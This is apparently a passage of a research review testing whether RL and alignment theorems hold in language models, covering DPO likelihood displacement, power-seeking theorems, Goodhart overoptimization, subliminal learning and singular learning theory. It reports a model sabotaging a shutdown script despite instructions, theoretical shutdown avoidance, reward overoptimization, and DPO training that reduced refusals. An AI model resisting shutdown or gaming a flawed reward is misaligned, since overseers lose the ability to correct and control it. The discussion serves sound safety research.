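Another tabular prediction about entropy has mostly failed. Mei and colleagues proved that adding an entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that such a bonus hardly helps language models. A likely reason is the large number of tokens to choose from. With a bonus of strength τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward. Suppose τ is 0.1 and one action has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. The best policy then chooses the right action 99.99% of the time if there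 are three actions, but only 31% of the time if there are 50,000, because the bonus spreads probability over so many wrong ones. The theorem is still correct, but it describes convergence to a policy that few developers would want.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers. Its derivation starts from the best possible policy in the second stage of RLHF:

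π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The standard model of human comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons by minimizing

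−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ turns a number into a probability. With enough comparisons and a policy that can represent any set of probabilities, the result is the same as with RLHF.

This loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. If both start at 10%, and the preferred answer falls to 3.7% and the rejected one to 0.5%, the loss improves even though 96% of the probability is now on other answers. When a tabular policy trains on one pair, the preferred answer's probability doesn't fall. Each small step raises its logit by δ and lowers the rejected answer's logit by the same amount, so log π(y⁺) changes by about δ(1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)), which is always positive.

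When language models are trained to prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer often becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes".

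Their explanation involves the vectors a model uses to score tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with a hidden vector h, which represents the text so far. For simplicity, suppose the output vectors are fixed at (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, 0). A step of length 1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +2. If the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 22%, 4% and 74%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, but "Yes" is now more likely than either.

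The same thing happened in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as preferred, and trained two models with DPO to refuse more often. Both refused less often afterward:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. The rates are for the requests used in training, but refusals fell by similar amounts on new requests.

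Razin and colleagues gave each text its own adjustable hidden vector and had all texts share the output vectors. This model is still unrealistic, but it is closer to a language model than a full table is, and it predicts the displacement that the tabular analysis doesn't. By Laymon's standard, this improvement supports their account. They also derived a score for how similar the hidden vectors of the two answers are. The probability of the preferred answer fell more in groups of examples with higher scores, and two simpler measures of similarity didn't predict these falls. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals.

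Displacement is often harmless, and DPO has made many models better at following instructions. When displacement does occur, it may come from shared weights or from gaps in the data, since comparing "No" with "Never" gives no information about "Yes", whatever the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that shared weights can cause failure even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair.

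One example uses the one-weight policy described above, now with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Training starts at w = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises w to match them, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer. With β = 1, B falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward falls to 1.85. A tabular policy could fit all the comparisons at once, even if some pairs were compared far more often than others. If the reward model is correct and training finds the best w, the second stage of RLHF would lower w instead and could not end with a lower average reward than it started with.

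Gopalan and colleagues proposed AuxDPO, which adds extra trainable variables to the loss to fit rewards that the policy can't represent. It consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences. Their analysis assumes the policy stays close to its starting point, so it applies better to light fine-tuning than to long runs.

### Telling the cases apart beforehand

A researcher can learn a lot by checking which step of each proof requires a tabular policy. The proof that low reward variance slows training has no such step. In the derivation of the entropy formula, only the second step requires one, so for a language model the formula could be wrong about the size of the change in entropy and still be right about which tokens cause it. DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on an assumption in the first equation, that the policy can represent the ideal probabilities.

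The predictions also cover different lengths of training. The entropy formula describes one small update, and Clip-Cov recalculates the covariance as training goes on, so an error in one step doesn't carry over to the next. The DPO result describes only the final policy, and the loss doesn't correct a fall in the preferred answer's probability along the way. But a developer can easily measure that probability and stop training when it falls.

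Researchers can make some of the necessary measurements before training starts. Razin's similarity score requires only one pass of the model over the data, and it would have flagged the pairs of refusals. The variance of a reward model's scores is just as easy to estimate from a sample of the language model's answers.

These criteria come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are an accommodation themselves, but they agree with one further case. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a different advantage rule to stop a policy from putting all its probability on one action. The rule limits how far each logit can move in total, which is easy to guarantee only if other updates don't change that logit. Outside the tabular setting, the policy didn't collapse, but it was unclear whether it would converge. A fairer test of the criteria would be to classify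 new tabular theorems by their proofs and publish the classification before running the experiments on language models.

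## Which theoretical predictions relevant to alignment have held in trained models?

Some theorems bear more directly on safety than those about tabular policies. They concern whether agents avoid shutdown, how far developers can optimize a model for a flawed measure of quality, and whether one model can pick up another's traits from unrelated data. Singular learning theory is more general and concerns which solutions learning favors.

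### Do trained agents tend to avoid shutdown?

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of three rooms, and its choice is permanent. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, it picks the option with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four options. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 999 rooms, it avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments.

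In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed this kind of counting into a theorem about finite decision problems. They define a state's power as the reward an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power ½, and one that offers a choice of two places to stay has power ⅔. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function.

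The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. It also counts every arrangement of rewards equally. A developer who wants an agent to shut down on request will try to choose one of the 6 arrangements that favor shutdown, so the share of all arrangements that favor it is little help in predicting which one the agent gets. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually aim for a good reward function, but say that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

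Turner later became more cautious about applying the result to trained agents. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that an agent trained with a reward may not learn to pursue it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They require only that changing a decision procedure's parameters, for example by swapping two rewards, can redirect its choices toward other outcomes. Their result covers many more kinds of agent, but we still need to know which parameters training produces.

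Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training picks a goal at random from all the goals that fit the agent's behavior so far. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or go to places it never saw in training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a new place the agent can keep returning to produces another goal that fits the training data equally well. Under that second goal, the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is 9.

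A place counts toward n only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. If that weight shrinks by 10% per step, a place 10 steps away qualifies, but if it halves at every step, the same place doesn't. n also depends on how a state is defined. If a language model's state is the text so far, no state repeats because the text only gets longer, so n is zero and the theorem gives no prediction.

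The least plausible assumption is that training chooses a goal at random, because a similar counting argument makes the wrong prediction about ordinary generalization. The functions that fit the CIFAR-10 training set divide evenly among the ten possible labels for any new image, so a random one would be right 10% of the time. The Inception network described earlier scored 85.75%, so training doesn't choose functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar could reply that their new situation differs from training much more than a new photograph does.

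*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. The claim is more informative if agents have a chance to gain near-absolute power.

Krakovna and Kramar give a proof but no experiment. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This is concerning but is weak evidence for the theorem, since a model trained to finish its tasks might do the same even if most possible goals favored shutdown. A better test would be to train many small agents from different starting weights and vary n. If the theorem describes them, at least 50% should avoid shutdown when n is 1 and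 at least 90% when n is 9. Until someone runs such a test, the theorems are a good reason to check for shutdown resistance, but we can't use them to predict how common it will be.

### Can theory predict when a reward model stops helping?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimized a language model against each one. The true reward, as scored by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

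They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for answers drawn from the new one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward R followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants α and β come from fitting the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1).

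Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so this was a real prediction. The extrapolation was smaller than the range of n suggests, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and its square root, d, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The simplest theory, which treats a reward model's score as the true reward plus independent noise, can't explain why the true reward falls. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Under stronger selection for high scores, the true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is also going wrong.

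*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x². If a policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, but its average score is about 20 points higher. If it gives answers with errors above a million one time in a thousand, the divergence falls to 0.02 and the gain rises to about 2,000 points. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergences would allow gains of at most 0.4 and 0.2 points. If errors are independent of quality, the answers with huge errors are no better than average, so a KL penalty can't prevent a policy from raising its score without improving its answers.

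However, the measurements in *Catastrophic Goodhart* were consistent with light-tailed errors in reward models. If such errors are independent of quality, the theory predicts that loosening the penalty keeps improving the true reward. If Gao and colleagues' reward models also had light-tailed errors, the fall in true reward must come from errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the fall in true reward geometrically, for finite decision problems with a tabular policy. A policy's expected reward is the inner product of the reward vector with a vector of how often the policy takes each action in each state. These visit vectors fill a region with flat sides. Training first moves the visit vector straight in the direction of the measured reward vector, but when it reaches a side, it turns and follows that side. If θ is the angle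 between the measured and true reward vectors, the true reward is certain to rise only while the path stays within 90° − θ of the measured reward vector. For example, if θ is 30°, the true reward is certain to rise until the path has turned by 60°.

Stopping at that point prevented the fall in every test but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training where the guarantee ends, which may be long before the peak. Developers would also need an upper limit on θ, which is hard to find without knowing the true reward.

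A fitted curve can predict where true reward peaks, but the prediction depends heavily on the formula. Suppose the true reward is 1 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula then puts the peak at a KL divergence of 9, and the reinforcement learning formula puts it at about 139. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, but that a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

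Theory has therefore explained how a peak can arise but hasn't predicted where it will occur in a language model, so developers have to keep collecting human judgments during training to find it.

### Subliminal learning from a shared starting point

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the model on these lists, and that copy became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that helps explain it.

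Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. When the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product with the teacher's step is

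⟨ηJᵀJΔ, Δ⟩ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The teacher's step followed the gradient of its own loss, so to a first approximation, the student's step can't raise that loss either.

The guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights. Suppose the trait depends on the first of two weights, and the teacher's output is 0.1 times the first weight plus the second. If the teacher raises the first weight by 1, its output rises by 0.1. A student with the same formula will raise both weights to match, but one whose output is −0.1 times the first weight plus the second will lower the first weight, moving away from the trait.

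The theorem also covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that a long training run stays aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with small handwritten-digit classifiers that had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to copy the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

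The student's gradient pointed partly toward better digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, but that is about four times the typical size for random directions in a network with 270,000 weights. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the theorem's mechanism, because changing the quantity in the proof eliminated the effect.

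*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to explain why more extra outputs and random-noise inputs both help. The paper's experiments agreed with the theory, but both effects were already known puzzles, so the agreement is partly accommodation of known results.

### Does subliminal learning require the same model?

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences hardly transferred traits between different base models. Their theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for a small effect in the right direction, but not that it is necessary, as many readers assumed.

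Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested subliminal learning in small Pythia language models. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that favored an animal, and counted a run as a success if the student was more likely than every control model to name that animal.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
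|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because the models in the second row had already diverged during pretraining on data in different orders. Transfer in the other rows was weak but occurred more often than expected by chance. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modeling language.

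Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student learned to count letters better from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

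Part of the signal may be simple enough for any model to learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% remained in OLMo models. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), describes a rival theory that allows for transfer between different models. It assumes that different models represent pairs of prompts and answers in roughly the same way, so the answers that a model that favors owls tends to give also push another model toward owls.

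The shared starting point matters less when the student copies the teacher's full probabilities for the next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 pairs the teacher had a larger effect than one built from the student's own base model. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing the names from the loss greatly reduced transfer.

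Researchers also disagree about which training conditions produce the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with the prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) also found that rewording the prompts usually suppresses the effect.

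Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, concluded that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues got transfer by training all the weights with plain SGD at a much higher learning rate, so earlier failures to get transfer don't show that LoRA or Adam is necessary. Training all the weights can also require far more data than the 10,000 examples Nief and colleagues used.

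Blank and colleagues predicted which traits would transfer, which the theorem doesn't do. Before any training, they added a vector representing each of 16 animals to a model's internal activations. The animals this made the model favor were mostly the ones that students later learned to prefer, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues no longer detected such a link after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

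The theorem's prediction has generally held where its main condition is met. The theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, and developers can't rely on it to rule out transfer between different models.

### Singular learning theory and its neglected terms

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning in models where many sets of weights give the same function. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow gradients. It gives every set of weights a probability based on a prior and the data. For a region of weights with lowest average loss L on n examples, the negative logarithm of its total probability is, apart from a constant shared by all regions,

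nL + λ log n + smaller terms

The region with the lowest value is the most probable. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast a region shrinks as we require its loss to be closer to the minimum. The volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For the loss u² + v², this region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. For the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)², it is a strip around a curve with width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Both losses have two weights, but the second solution is simpler by this measure.

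Suppose solution A has a λ of 10 and solution B has a λ of 20, but B's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example. At 10,000 examples, B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 10 nats, while A's simplicity gives it an advantage of 10 × ln 10,000, or about 92 nats, so the theory predicts solution A. At a million examples, B's advantage is 1,000 nats and A's is 138, so the theory predicts solution B. The predicted switch occurs at about 117,000 examples.

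The smaller terms can change this prediction. In this example, A's lead never exceeds about 82 nats, so a constant term of 100 nats in B's favor would remove the switch. A constant that large is easy to get in a big network, because halving the width of A's region in 144 directions is enough.

In 2026, commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* disagreed about the terms that the theory's formula neglects. One defended the theory against the charge that it applies only to infinite data. This commenter agreed that the neglected terms could be larger than the leading ones at any given n, but compared the formula to approximations that physicists use successfully. On this view, we need experiments, not just theory, to find out when such an approximation is valid.

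The critic guessed that networks already generalize correctly at values of n where the neglected terms still matter more than the ones the theory keeps, especially when the networks have far more weights than examples. The critic also argued that experiments are not the only way to settle the question, because theorists can estimate the neglected terms or work out particular cases. Experiments may also mislead if a method for estimating λ measures something else.

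In 2024 Zach Furman and Edmund Lau reported accurate estimates of the local learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists can calculate the correct value. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for transformers, or that the terms the theory neglects are small.

Real training uses SGD rather than Bayesian learning. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Lau and colleagues studied a small model whose main solutions they could work out. They found that the solutions determining the Bayesian learner's switches also shape SGD training, which tends to move from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with low loss. The theory's defender in the 2026 exchange expects such links to hold more widely, but agrees that the theory doesn't yet explain why SGD generalizes. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* predicts that a useful theory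 of deep learning will build on singular learning theory. That may happen, but so far singular learning theory has support in simple models and has produced no confirmed forecast of whether a large model will behave safely.

A better test would be to calculate, with the constant terms included, the number of examples at which a small network switches between two known solutions, and then train the network with SGD. If the formula without the constant terms predicts the switch about as well as the full calculation, those terms are small enough to ignore in that network.

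### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence we should require for a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. We need more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

How probable a theory must be before it is worth acting on depends on its use. If acting on a correct theory gains B and acting on a wrong one loses C, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the theory is correct exceeds C/(B + C). For an experiment that gains 10 units if the theory is right and wastes 1 if it is wrong, that threshold is about 9%. If a developer uses the theory as an assurance that a model is safe, a mistake might do 10,000 times as much harm as being right does good, which raises the threshold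 to about 99.99%.

In the earlier example, one successful prediction raised a theory's odds from 10 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 67%. That is more than enough to justify running the experiment, but not enough to give the assurance. To reach 10,000 to 1 in favor, the theory would need four independent successes of the same strength in total. Tests on similar models are rarely independent, because one wrong auxiliary assumption can affect all of them.

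Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report only probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability must accept that it is correct, which carries the same kind of risk. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices made within a study, such as how to classify unclear evidence. For example, Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the student beat every control. This strict rule helps avoid false alarms, but a safety team worried about missing a weak effect might prefer a looser one.

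The same theory can therefore have enough support for one use and too little for another. The shutdown theorems rest on doubtful assumptions, but they are reason enough to run a test that takes little effort, since a false alarm would do little harm. The theorem about subliminal learning has much better evidence, and a researcher can use it to choose which pairs of models to study first. But a developer who skips testing because the teacher and student have different base models is relying on a claim that does not follow from the theorem and that experiments have contradicted.
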